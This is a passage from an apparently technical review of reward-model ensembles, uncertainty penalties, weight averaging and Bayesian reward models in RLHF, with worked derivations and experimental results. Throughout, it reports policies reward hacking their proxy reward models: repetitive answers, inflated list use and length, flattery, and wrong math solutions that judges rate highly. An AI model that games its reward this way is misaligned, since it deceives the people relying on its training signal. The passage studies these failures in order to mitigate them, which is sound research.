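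Without a KL penalty, both cautious rules reduced overoptimization, but the gold reward still declined late in training. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped the decline without a noticeable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which kept the policy so close to its starting point that it gave up much of the possible gain. Under label noise, the mean did best with a weight of 0.1. When Coste and colleagues extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps with the weight at 0.01, the ensembles' gold reward stayed near its peak. The ensembles also kept their advantage over single models when label noise rose to 35%.

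They also tracked how much the five models disagreed about the policy's responses during training. With noisy labels, the variance between the models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean score, but only about 20% with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. The policy trained on the mean was drifting toward responses that the models scored very differently, perhaps because some of them overrated those responses. The penalty kept the policy on responses where the models agreed, although agreement alone doesn't show that their scores were right.

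In sample answers about the closest airport to Seattle, a policy trained on a single reward model named Seattle-Tacoma and then repeatedly called it a major hub for a variety of airlines. The policies trained with cautious rules gave shorter and more varied answers, but one placed the airport 43 miles away and another placed it 70 miles east of the city. It is about 14 miles south of downtown. The ensemble removed the repetition, an obvious symptom of reward hacking, but did not make the answers true, and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy may not have learned the right distance anyway.

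Increasing the ensemble from three models to four visibly improved the results, but a fifth usually added little. Most reasonable values of λ worked about equally well. Using more comparisons or larger proxies improved the results further. The ensembles kept their advantage over single models even when the proxies were nearly as large as the policy.

### One formula for the three rules

Coste and colleagues presented the mean, the worst case and the variance penalty as separate options. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived all three from one formula. They treat a response's reward r as uncertain, with a probability distribution p that could come from an ensemble or a posterior. They then ask which single number should take its place in training. Their cautious answer is

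R = −b log E[exp(−r/b)],

where the average is over p and b is a positive number that controls the amount of caution. A smaller b means more caution.

The formula comes from an imaginary contest. An adversary may replace p with a less favorable distribution q, but must pay b for every nat of KL divergence between q and p. The adversary therefore chooses q to minimize

E_q[r] + b · KL(q ‖ p).

The adversary does best by multiplying the probability of each reward by exp(−r/b) and rescaling the results to sum to 1, which moves probability toward low rewards. For this q, log(q/p) equals −r/b − log E[exp(−r/b)]. Averaging that over q and multiplying by b gives the adversary's penalty, −E_q[r] − b log E[exp(−r/b)]. Adding E_q[r] cancels the first term and leaves the formula, −b log E[exp(−r/b)].

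When b is very large, the penalty for changing p is too high for the adversary to change it, so R is the mean score. When b is close to zero, there is almost no penalty, so the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score and R equals that score.

The variance penalty appears when p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². To find E[exp(−r/b)], combine the exponent of the normal density with −r/b and complete the square:

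−(r − μ)²/(2σ²) − r/b = −(r − μ + σ²/b)²/(2σ²) − μ/b + σ²/(2b²).

The first term on the right belongs to another normal density with the same variance, centered at μ − σ²/b, which integrates to 1. The other two terms don't depend on r, so

E[exp(−r/b)] = exp(−μ/b + σ²/(2b²)).

Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −b gives

R = μ − σ²/(2b).

This is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2b), so the λ of 0.5 in the example corresponds to b = 1.

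Five scores are not a normal distribution, so the exact formula and the variance penalty can give different answers. At b = 1, the average of exp(−r) over B's five scores is 0.632, and R is −log 0.632 = 0.46. The same calculation gives 1.99 for A. The table compares the two methods at three levels of caution:

| b | A, exact | B, exact | A, variance penalty | B, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
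| 10 | 2.00 | 2.16 | 2.00 | 2.17 |
| 1 | 1.99 | 0.46 | 1.99 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 1.92 | −0.84 | 1.90 | −20.8 |

At b = 10, the caution is so slight that B still wins. At b = 0.1, the exact formula gives B a value close to its worst score of −1, while the variance penalty gives −20.8, far below any ensemble member's score. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the members' own scores could justify such a value. The variance penalty also lowers the reward as much for an unusually high score as for an unusually low one. At b = 1, a response that scores 2 with four models and 7 with the fifth gets a penalized reward of 1.0, although no model scored it below 2. The exact formula gives 2.22.

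Hahami and colleagues suggest setting b equal to the weight of the KL penalty, leaving one setting to choose instead of two. Coste and colleagues' results don't fit that suggestion well. Their KL weight of 0.01 would imply λ = 50, but they used λ values of 0.1 and 0.5. With λ = 50, even A's tiny disagreement would halve its reward, and B would score about −230. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings serve different purposes and need not be equal, and that a freely chosen λ may be compensating for variances that are on the wrong scale. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't test which choice works better.

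### Why five scores are a weak basis for a variance

Every version of the penalty depends on a variance estimated from a few scores. For k independent draws from a normal distribution, the estimated variance has a typical relative error of √(2/(k − 1)), which is about 71% for five models. A penalty that should be 2 could easily come out as 0.6 or 3.4. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 200 models. With only five scores, the convention for computing the variance also matters. When estimating from a sample, statisticians usually divide the sum of squared distances by one less than the number of scores. Dividing by four instead of five raises B's variance from 4.64 to 5.8 and lowers its penalized reward from 0.08 to −0.5.

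Optimization can exploit these errors. The sample variance of five normal draws is less than a quarter of the true variance about 9% of the time. If scores were independent across responses, more than 1,000 of 12,500 sampled responses would have their variance underestimated by a factor of at least four. A search for the highest penalized reward would favor responses with both an inflated mean and an underestimated variance.

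Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles. The exact formula also depends on the skew and tails of the distribution, which are even harder to estimate from five scores, and a single low score can dominate the result when b is small. Coste and colleagues got good results, which suggests that a rough estimate can be useful when the differences in disagreement are large. In the example, B's variance is 232 times A's, so an error of 71% in either would not change the choice.

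### Why a Bayesian argument can favor uncertain responses

Hahami and colleagues' framework has a second branch, in which uncertainty raises the reward. It starts from a standard description of RLHF as Bayesian inference, where the starting policy is the prior over responses and the trained policy is the posterior after learning that a response was a "success". The probability of success is assumed to be proportional to exp(r/b), where r is the reward and b is the KL weight. If r is known, the posterior is the usual optimal policy for RLHF with a KL penalty.

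If r is uncertain, Bayes' rule averages the probability of success over its possible values. The reward that produces the same policy is

R = b log E[exp(r/b)].

A high possible reward raises this average more than an equally distant low one reduces it, because the exponential curve gets steeper as r rises. The result is never below the mean, and for a normal distribution it is μ + σ²/(2b). At b = 1, A scores 2.01 and B scores 3.81, so B wins. B's highest score of 5 accounts for about two-thirds of its average probability of success.

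A Bayesian need not be this optimistic, because the effect comes from assuming that success grows exponentially with the reward. An agent that maximizes its expected reward, less the KL penalty, would use the mean and ignore the spread. Russell makes the same point about uncertainty that an agent has no chance to resolve. The reasons for lowering uncertain rewards are that the optimizer searches for overestimates and that p may itself be wrong, which is why the cautious branch allows an adversary to change p.

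### Newer models, repeated rounds and real people

Coste and colleagues called for tests on other datasets and larger models. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, included one in a comparison of several methods. They used two sizes of Pythia and two of Qwen2.5, a newer family of open models, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano as the gold judge. Their ensembles had three members, and the penalty was proportional to the standard deviation of the scores instead of the variance. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the gold judge preferred the policy's response to a reference answer:

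| Task and policy | Before optimization | One reward model | Three models with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 |
| Summarization, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 |
| Summarization, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 |
| Summarization, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 |

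On summarization, the ensemble did worse than a single reward model in every case. On AlpacaFarm, the source of Coste and colleagues' prompts, the ensemble did better, but only because optimizing against a single model made the policy worse than it was at the start, while optimizing against the ensemble left it about the same.

Several differences could explain the poor summarization results. Ono and colleagues used smaller models in the ensemble than in the single-model runs to keep the total size comparable. But model size wasn't the main problem for the 1B policy, because an ensemble of three full-size models scored only 5.9%. Three members may be too few, given the gap Coste and colleagues saw between three and four. Some of the figures also come from a single training run, and the comparison appears in a paper that proposes a competing method. The judge doesn't seem to be the cause,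 since a third model, Gemma 3, also ranked the 1B ensemble policy below the single-model one. One of that policy's summaries was little more than the word "help" repeated. Training would favor such a summary only if all three models rated it too highly or the penalty for their disagreement was too weak.

Coste and colleagues also left open whether ensembles would help when developers keep collecting comparisons and retraining the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four such rounds with the same gold model and AlpacaFarm prompts, using a 410-million-parameter policy. Averaging the reward models from all rounds so far gave no significant gain over using only the latest one. Training a single new model on all the comparisons collected so far worked better. Mean and worst-case ensembles both improved substantially when the reward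 models grew from 70 million to 160 million parameters, and they nearly matched the single model by the fourth round. Some overoptimization remained with every method tested. But these ensembles combined models trained on different data from different rounds, so the study doesn't show whether five models trained on the same latest data would have helped.

All these policies are tiny by 2026 standards. A more capable policy might find reward model errors that these policies could not reach, while reward models built on stronger language models might make fewer errors. The experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

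The simulated judge always gives the same answer to the same question, and flipping a quarter of its labels is a crude substitute for human disagreement. Random flips affect obvious choices as often as close ones, whereas in the Bradley-Terry model, people disagree mostly about close ones. Human errors can also be systematic. If raters consistently reward confident or lengthy answers, all five models will learn to do the same, and their scores will agree.

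Treating one judge's scores as the truth also makes it hard to tell whether an experiment is measuring the reward models' errors or the judge's. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider a judge whose score equals the true quality plus independent noise. Subtracting the judge's score from each ensemble member's score adds the same noise to every measured error, so the judge's mistakes look exactly like mistakes that all the members share. The disagreement between members stays the same. Afrin and Shihab show that a second judge with independent errors, such as an exact checker alongside a language model, can separate the judge's errors from the members' shared errors.

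The opposite confusion is also possible in Coste and colleagues' design. Their proxies learned from the gold model's labels, so if that model overrated a certain kind of answer, the policy's shift toward such answers would count as an improvement.

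## Errors that all ensemble members share

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on a simulated judge's preferences, varying only the fine-tuning seed. Eisenstein and colleagues ran a similar test with human comparisons and more varied reward models. Their ensembles also beat single reward models, but policies trained against the ensembles still learned several tricks that all the members rewarded.

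### Twenty-five reward models per task

The team pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in a random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text used for training. For each task, it then fine-tuned every copy five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models at each size. A "pretraining ensemble" combined one reward model from each of the five copies, while a "fine-tuning ensemble" combined all five from the same copy, much as Coste and colleagues had done.

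Two of the three tasks used human comparisons, one of Reddit post summaries and the other of an assistant's replies in conversations. In the third, the policy wrote news summaries, and the reward came from models trained to check whether one text supports another. A larger T5 reward model, fine-tuned on the same data, stood in for the gold reward. The first two tasks also had a second judge, PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen the reward data.

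The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on the summary comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more on responses that one of them had selected. When a 3-billion-parameter model chose the best of 64 summaries, a second model from the same pretrained copy made the same choice 43% of the time, and a model from a different copy did so 26% of the time. Machine learning researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the training data and test accuracy don't determine how a model will behave on inputs unlike the data.

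The reward model that chose the summaries gave them an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Other models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy gave the chosen summaries 2.63, and models from different copies gave them 2.35. About half of the visible overestimate of 0.53 (2.88 minus 2.35) therefore came from the fine-tuning run and half from the pretraining run. A fine-tuning ensemble can average out only the part that comes from fine-tuning. Any error common to all 25 models would raise all three scores for the chosen summaries, so this comparison cannot detect it.

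### What different pretraining adds

The table shows how often the larger T5 judge preferred the best of 64 Reddit summaries to a summary from the starting policy. Both ensembles averaged their members' scores.

| Size of each reward model | One model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

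Different pretraining helped at every size, but so did using a larger model. Five 770-million-parameter models did about as well as one 3-billion-parameter model, despite having more parameters in total. Five of the smallest models did clearly worse than one medium-sized model. Building a pretraining ensemble also takes more compute than fine-tuning copies of an existing model, because each member has to be pretrained separately.

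More cautious ways of combining the scores made little difference. At the largest size, the pretraining ensemble's win rate was 90.0% with the mean, 89.5% with the mean minus one standard deviation and 88.3% with the lowest score. The cautious rules did slightly better than the mean only with smaller models.

Reinforcement learning moved the policies much farther from their starting point than best-of-n did, and some of the reinforcement learning policies overoptimized. The next table shows the T5 judge's average reward on the conversation task for policies trained with the smallest reward models and the mean rule. A lower KL weight lets the policy move farther.

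| KL weight | One model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a single reward model, reducing the KL weight from 0.1 to 0.05 made the policy worse. With the pretraining ensemble, the policy still improved at 0.05 but got worse at lower weights. Subtracting a standard deviation didn't prevent this decline, and at a weight of 0.025 it lowered the pretraining ensemble's result from 1.22 to 0.64. With the 3-billion-parameter reward models, however, the pretraining ensemble's gold reward was still rising at the lowest KL weight tested.

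That judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it could share their mistakes. PaLM 2's ratings also favored the ensembles over single models but showed more overoptimization in reinforcement learning, with win rates falling as policies moved away from their starting point. An evaluator trained on the same data as the reward models can therefore make an ensemble look safer than it is.

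### Tricks that survived the ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways in which the trained policies differed sharply from both the starting policy and the human data. They trained policies against a pretraining ensemble of 770-million-parameter models and against each of its members separately, and found several:

- On the conversation task, about 8% of the responses in the human data were lists. After training against the ensemble, about 50% were.
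- The Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage that they copied from the post.
- The news summaries became shorter and soon contained far fewer numbers. A summary that makes fewer specific claims has fewer chances to contradict its source.

Policies trained against individual members mostly drifted the same way, though only three of the five members raised the use of lists to about 50%. If the members had made different mistakes, the policies would have drifted in different directions and averaging would have canceled much of the effect. The ensemble in this test used the mean score. Taking the lowest score instead might have limited the increase in lists somewhat.

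The lists and the long summaries seem to have different causes. Raters had preferred slightly longer summaries, so the reward models learned a real pattern, but they applied it to summaries far longer than any in the data. Raters had shown no overall preference for lists, which were equally common among preferred and rejected responses. The models apparently all learned to reward lists by generalizing in the same way from other features of the data.

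Eisenstein and colleagues explain why ensemble members can agree on a wrong score. Members tend to disagree about close calls, near the boundary between good and bad responses, but optimization can push responses far from that boundary, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The researchers suggest estimating uncertainty from a response's distance to the training data instead.

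These statistics show that the policies changed their style, but they do not measure how much worse people would have found the results. A list is sometimes the best format, and a longer summary can be more informative. No human raters judged the trained policies. Still, one would expect a policy exploiting a flaw in its reward to produce some features at several times their usual frequency, and PaLM 2's falling win rates suggest that quality did suffer.

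### Why a penalty cannot detect a shared bias

Suppose a bad response has a true reward of −1, and every reward model overrates it by 3. Each model also adds its own random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Ignoring sampling error, the ensemble's mean score is 2 and its variance is 0.25. Subtracting half the variance as a penalty lowers this to 1.875. A good response with a true reward of 1 and no shared bias scores at most 1, or 0.875 if its scores have the same variance, so the bad response still ranks well above it.

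If the models disagree equally about both responses, raising the penalty doesn't help, because both scores fall by the same amount. The worst-case rule fails too, because the lowest of five scores would average about 1.4 for the bad response and 0.4 for the good one. Even if the models agreed perfectly about the good response, the penalty on the bad one would have to exceed four times the variance to reverse the ranking.

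Adding members makes the ensemble more confident in the wrong answer. The standard error of the mean falls from about 0.22 with five members to about 0.02 with 500, but the mean stays centered on 2. An agent that took the members' spread as its uncertainty about the response's value would put the chance that the value is below zero at about 1 in 30,000, so it would also see almost no reason to defer to anyone before acting.

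In practice, errors are partly shared and partly individual. If each model's errors have variance s² and any two models' errors have correlation ρ, the error of an n-model average has variance

s² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 0.6s², compared with 0.2s² for five independent models. Adding more models can't reduce it below 0.5s², which two independent models would achieve. Afrin and Shihab similarly point out that adding AI judges with correlated errors to a panel doesn't add information in proportion to the number of votes.

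### What a very large ensemble converges to

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) treats the reward models r₁, …, rₙ in an ensemble as independent draws from one training procedure. Let Rₙ be their mean, and let r̄ be the average over all the models the procedure could produce. As n increases, the gold reward of the policy optimal for Rₙ under a KL penalty approaches that of the policy optimal for r̄ under the same penalty, and the expected gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

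The proof has two steps. Write G(r) for the expected gold reward of the optimal policy for a reward function r. If all rewards are bounded, then for any two reward functions r and s,

|G(r) − G(s)| ≤ C · SD(gold) · ‖r − s‖.

Here SD(gold) is the standard deviation of the gold reward over the starting policy's responses, and ‖r − s‖ is the root-mean-square difference between the two rewards over those responses. By this bound, similar rewards lead to similar results. The second step applies the bound to Rₙ and r̄. Independent errors average out, so the typical distance between Rₙ and r̄ is proportional to 1/√n, and quadrupling the ensemble size halves the bound.

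The constant C can be as large as e^(2m/β)/β, where m is the largest absolute score and β is the KL weight. With scores up to 3 and a weight of 0.1, this maximum is about 10²⁷. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for an ensemble of five, although it does identify the limit that a growing ensemble approaches and how the gap shrinks.

The limit is the gold policy only if r̄ is unbiased, meaning it equals the gold reward up to a constant for each prompt. Suppose the starting policy produces the example's good and bad responses with equal probability, so its average gold reward is 0. With β = 1, the gold policy would produce the good response 88% of the time and average 0.76. An infinitely large biased ensemble scores the good response 1 and the bad one 2. Its policy would produce the good response only 27% of the time and average −0.46, which is worse than no optimization.

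A weaker KL penalty makes this worse. At β = 0.5, the biased policy chooses the good response 12% of the time and averages −0.76. The shared error of 3 multiplies the odds of the bad response by e^(3/β), which is about 20 at β = 1 and about 400 at β = 0.5. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the loss of gold reward depends on the reward error through the same kind of exponential.

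The theorem also helps explain why ensembles benefit from members with different pretraining. A fine-tuning ensemble converges to the average of the reward models that one pretrained model could yield, so it keeps that model's peculiarities. A pretraining ensemble averages over those peculiarities too. But all its members have the same architecture, the same source of web text and the same human comparisons, and any bias from those remains however many members are added. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did no experiments with ensembles, but they cite Eisenstein and colleagues' results as an example of this kind of bias.

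Using different models as judges may not be enough either. In an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models evaluated a policy's solutions to grade-school math problems. The policy's true accuracy, checked against known answers, rose at first and then fell, while the reward from the combined evaluators kept rising. The policy had learned to write wrong solutions that the whole panel rated highly. Combining evaluators smoothed the reward but did not prevent the late collapse also seen with a single evaluator.

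### Several heads on one network

Ordinary ensembles need a lot of memory and computation even without separate pretraining, because a system with five reward models must store all five and run each one on every response. Some designs reduce this by having the members share most of their parameters, but that could also make them share more errors. Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving suggested in 2022 that their own reward ensembles performed poorly because the members all started from the same pretrained model.

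In the ensemble design that needs the least computation, the members share almost all their parameters. A reward model has a large network that turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called features, and a small final layer, called a head, that computes the score as a weighted sum of the features. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) puts three heads on one network and uses the lowest of their scores. In tests on AlpacaFarm prompts with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, a reward model of the same size and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, the three heads reached a gold reward similar to that of three complete reward models. They also needed less memory and only one pass over the training data, compared with three for each complete model.

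This result shows that heads can replace a conventional ensemble in that setting, but conventional ensembles are themselves poor at avoiding shared errors. The heads can differ only in how they weight the network's features. If the network gives a true answer and a fluent false one the same features, each head must score them equally. Adding heads can't fix this, and Ahmed and colleagues suspect that using many more than three may add noise instead of useful diversity.

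### Small adapters with a diversity term

A less extreme option is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a pretrained model and trains a small correction to its weights. For a d × d weight matrix W, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B is d × r, A is r × d, and r is much smaller than d. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, A and B together contain about 66,000 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in W. Each ensemble member needs only its own A and B. Unlike separate heads, these corrections can change the features.

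In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that five ensemble members with different random starting points were still too similar, so they added a term to the training loss that rewards diversity. To compute it, they stack the members' LoRA A matrices into one tall matrix and divide its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). For two members with one row each, both of length 1, the ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and about 1.41 if they are perpendicular. Maximizing the ratio pushes the members to use different directions.

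One comparison used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and human comparisons of assistant replies. A single fully fine-tuned reward model reached 68.5% accuracy, the plain LoRA ensemble reached 71.0%, and the ensemble with the diversity term reached 72.0%. The ensembles trained 1.25% of the parameters. With a much smaller model on summaries, the three methods were within half a point of one another.

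During policy training, disagreement in the plain ensemble rose steeply early on, which made it hard to tell good responses from overoptimized ones later. With the diversity term, disagreement rose more gradually as the policy moved away from its starting point. Zhai and colleagues then trained one policy on the ensemble's mean score and another on the mean minus a penalty based on the standard deviation. On summaries, training on the mean led to clear overoptimization even with the diverse ensemble, while the penalty eliminated it across four random seeds.

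That is a better result for an uncertainty penalty than Eisenstein and colleagues found, but the test was less demanding. On the summarization task, Zhai and colleagues had the gold model relabel all the comparisons, so the experiment could not reveal biases that reward models learn from people. On the assistant task, people labeled the comparisons, but the gold model was trained partly on the same dataset. Zhai and colleagues also compared the penalized ensemble with a single reward model rather than a full-size ensemble.

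The loss fits only the members' average score to the comparisons, so an individual member need not predict people's choices well on its own. Some of the spread may therefore arise because the members are not fitted individually, rather than from uncertainty about the response. Members whose weights differ in direction can also make the same mistakes. For example, five diverse adapters could all learn to overrate long answers. Zhai and colleagues warn that the penalty can be too conservative toward good responses close to the training data.

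LoRA members seem to be more useful than separate heads. The literature review in *UMM-RM* (2025) reports a direct comparison that found LoRA ensembles more effective against reward hacking. This fits the idea that members need enough freedom to develop different features, though members of both designs still inherit what is in the frozen or shared network.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

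In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) merged the ensemble members into one model. They fine-tuned several reward models that shared a pretrained model but differed in data order, learning rate, dropout and the checkpoint of the instruction-tuned model they started from. They then averaged the weights to produce a weight-averaged reward model, which takes no more compute to run than a single member.

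Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model can be merged by averaging their weights, because the weights remain close enough together. That similarity also limits an ensemble's ability to expose errors. On new summaries, a blend of two reward models was at least as accurate as the average of their accuracies, weighted in the same proportions. Networks trained from scratch may store the same information in different places, so averaging their weights normally produces a useless model. The method therefore could not merge Eisenstein and colleagues' pretraining ensembles.

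One advantage of averaging weights over averaging scores is that it gives relatively less influence to features that few training runs learn. In a simplified two-layer model where each run learns to use a certain feature with probability p, a very large ordinary ensemble gives that feature a weight proportional to p. In the weight-averaged network, the feature passes through two averaged layers, each of which scales it by p, so its weight is proportional to p². A feature that 90% of runs learn then counts about 20 times as much as one that 20% learn, compared with 4.5 times in an ordinary ensemble.

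Weight averaging helps when rare features are accidental, such as patterns that a model uses to memorize mislabeled examples in one training run. When Ramé and colleagues swapped a quarter of the training labels, the weight-averaged model memorized fewer of the wrong labels than an ordinary ensemble and was more accurate on new kinds of summaries.

But the same formula implies that weight averaging also favors shared mistakes. Suppose every run learns that longer summaries are better, while only 60% learn to notice a certain kind of factual error. Length then counts 1.7 times as much as the error check in an ordinary ensemble and 2.8 times as much after weight averaging. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if each reward model relies mainly on length, the averaged model probably will too.

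In experiments by Ramé and colleagues, a policy trained with six averaged reward models beat one trained with the best single model 79.4% of the time, according to an AI judge. Averaging more models delayed overoptimization, but the reward measured by a larger control model eventually collapsed, and going from six models to ten did not raise its peak. The comparison with ordinary ensembles is limited because the researchers tested only two-member ones, citing the computation required. The AI judge had also labeled the training comparisons, so a policy that learned its biases would have scored well.

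Weight averaging also discards the disagreement between ensemble members. The merged model gives each response a single score, so there is no spread to subtract from the score or to use for flagging doubtful answers and choosing comparisons for people to label. Ramé and colleagues list this as a disadvantage, although they note that simple averages had often done about as well as rules that used the spread. A developer could keep the separate models for choosing comparisons, but would then have to store and run all of them.

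This form of ensembling has nevertheless been used to train a widely available model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of open models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, whose reinforcement learning used weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback. Training also used rewards from running code and from known answers to math problems. These checks can catch some errors that reward models trained on human judgments share, but there is no equivalent check for whether a reply is helpful. The report describes the whole recipe together, so Gemma 3's performance doesn't show how much the weight averaging contributed.

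## A Bayesian posterior over one reward model's weights

A Bayesian method can estimate uncertainty from a single trained reward model instead of an ensemble. Many slightly different settings of the model's weights would fit the human comparisons almost as well as the trained weights do, and a posterior gives each setting a probability. A response's score is uncertain if it differs across the probable settings.

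*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to reward hacking. In its example, a policy trained for too long against an ordinary reward model is asked for a company that gives back to the community, and its answer ends in repetitions of "ensure quality and quality". The reward model scored this answer 7.1, while the gold model scored it −0.9. The training comparisons probably contained nothing like this answer, so a good uncertainty estimate should have flagged the score as unreliable.

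### The Laplace approximation

By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a weight setting θ is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that it gives to the observed comparisons. A reward model has far too many possible settings to compute this for all of them. The Laplace approximation replaces the true posterior with a normal distribution around the best setting, in four steps:

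1. Find the best weights. Training finds the setting θ* that best explains the comparisons. The prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ for each weight, adds a mild pull toward small weights.
2. Measure the curvature of the loss at θ*. If a small change in a weight makes the comparisons much less probable, the data determine that weight well. If the loss is nearly flat, many values fit. A matrix F records the curvature in every direction.
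3. Treat the posterior as a normal distribution with mean θ* and covariance Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. High curvature gives low variance.
4. Convert uncertainty about weights into uncertainty about a score. Let g list how fast a response's score changes with each weight. Near θ*, the score is roughly r* + g·(θ − θ*), so it has a normal distribution with mean r* and variance Λ = gᵀΣg.

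The posterior mean r* is the reward model's original score. Ono and colleagues show that averaging over a posterior on a reward model's final layer gives the ordinary reinforcement learning update. The posterior affects the policy only if the developer also uses its spread.

### A worked example with two weights

Suppose a reward model scores answers on two features, detail and praise for the user, with one weight for each, and λ = 1. In 100 comparisons, the answers differ by one unit of detail, and people choose the more detailed answer 73 times. In five others, the answers differ by one unit of praise, and people choose the more flattering answer every time.

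In the Bradley-Terry model, each comparison adds p(1 − p)u² to the curvature, where u is the difference in the feature and p is the predicted probability of the choice. Close calls therefore count for more than predictable ones, as *RewardUQ* points out. The best weight for detail is 0.95. The data contribute a curvature of about 20.1 and the prior adds 1, so the variance is 1/21.1, or 0.047. The best weight for praise is 1.18, with a curvature of only 0.9 from the data and a variance of 1/1.9, or 0.53. (Without the prior, five unanimous votes would push this weight toward infinity.)

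Now compare a detailed answer with a flattering one, using a penalty of half the variance:

| Response | Detail | Praise | Score | Variance | Score − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 2.84 | 0.43 | 2.63 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4.48 | 4.78 | 2.09 |

B has the higher ordinary score because the model extrapolates from five votes about one unit of praise to an answer with three units. The variance grows with the square of the number of units, so praise contributes 9 × 0.53, almost all of B's variance. Another thousand comparisons about detail would leave that contribution unchanged. With the penalty, A ranks first for any multiplier above about 0.38.

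A real reward model has too many weights for this calculation. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns et al., 2023) made it practical by covering only the LoRA adapters, the small trainable corrections to a frozen network. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this leaves about 6 million weights, but their full covariance matrix would still have 36 trillion entries. The method therefore ignores correlations between layers and approximates each layer's curvature as a product of two smaller matrices, one of which is compressed further. It doesn't change the fine-tuning procedure or the fine-tuned weights.

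A version that needs less computation puts a posterior over only the final layer's weights. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) does this with a final layer of about 512 parameters on a frozen language model, and uses the resulting variances to choose which questions to ask people. This version treats everything the network computes before the final layer as known.

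### The best-of-n experiment

Yang and colleagues used the same 1.4-billion-parameter policy, 7-billion-parameter gold model and AlpacaFarm prompts as Coste and colleagues. Their proxy was a 70-million-parameter Pythia model with LoRA adapters, trained on the gold model's preferences. They sampled 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts. For each value of n, they calculated the average result over every subset of n responses, so they didn't need new samples. With three responses and n = 2, for example, the highest-scoring response is selected in two of the three subsets and the middle one in the third.

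They tested two penalties, where k sets the strength:

- Standard deviation: r* − k√Λ
- Variance: r* − kΛ

With the ordinary proxy, the gold score fell at large n. Both penalties gave considerably better gold scores, and the variance penalty may have been slightly better at smaller n. The amount subtracted also grew with n, so the search was finding responses whose rewards were uncertain under the posterior.

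The two penalties can differ because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary for each prompt. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt provide no information about features those answers share, such as the prompt's topic. These features keep their prior variance, which adds the same amount to the variance of every answer. This added variance lowers every score equally under the variance penalty, preserving the ranking, but can change the ranking under the standard deviation penalty. If shared features add 16 to both variances in the example, the standard deviations of A and B change from 0.65 and 2.19 to 4.05 and 4.56. The multiplier needed to put A first then rises from about 1.1 to 3.2.

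Ensembles without a posterior also did much better than a single proxy, and giving each member its own Laplace posterior improved the results further. Yang and colleagues combined n members by averaging their scores and dividing the sum of their variances by n². This treats the members' errors as independent, although all the members learned from the same comparisons, and it leaves out the disagreement between their scores. If each of the five scores for the earlier response (5, 4, 3, 1 and −1) had a variance of 1, the combined variance would be 0.2. Treating the five models as equally likely alternatives would add the variance between the scores, 4.64, to the average variance of 1, giving 5.64.

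All these results are for best-of-n. According to the paper's conclusion, the method also achieved the highest gold reward in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, but the results section includes no such experiment. The best-of-n results may not carry over to reinforcement learning, which can move much farther from the training responses, where the straight-line approximation in the fourth step may fail.

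### Models that output a mean and a variance

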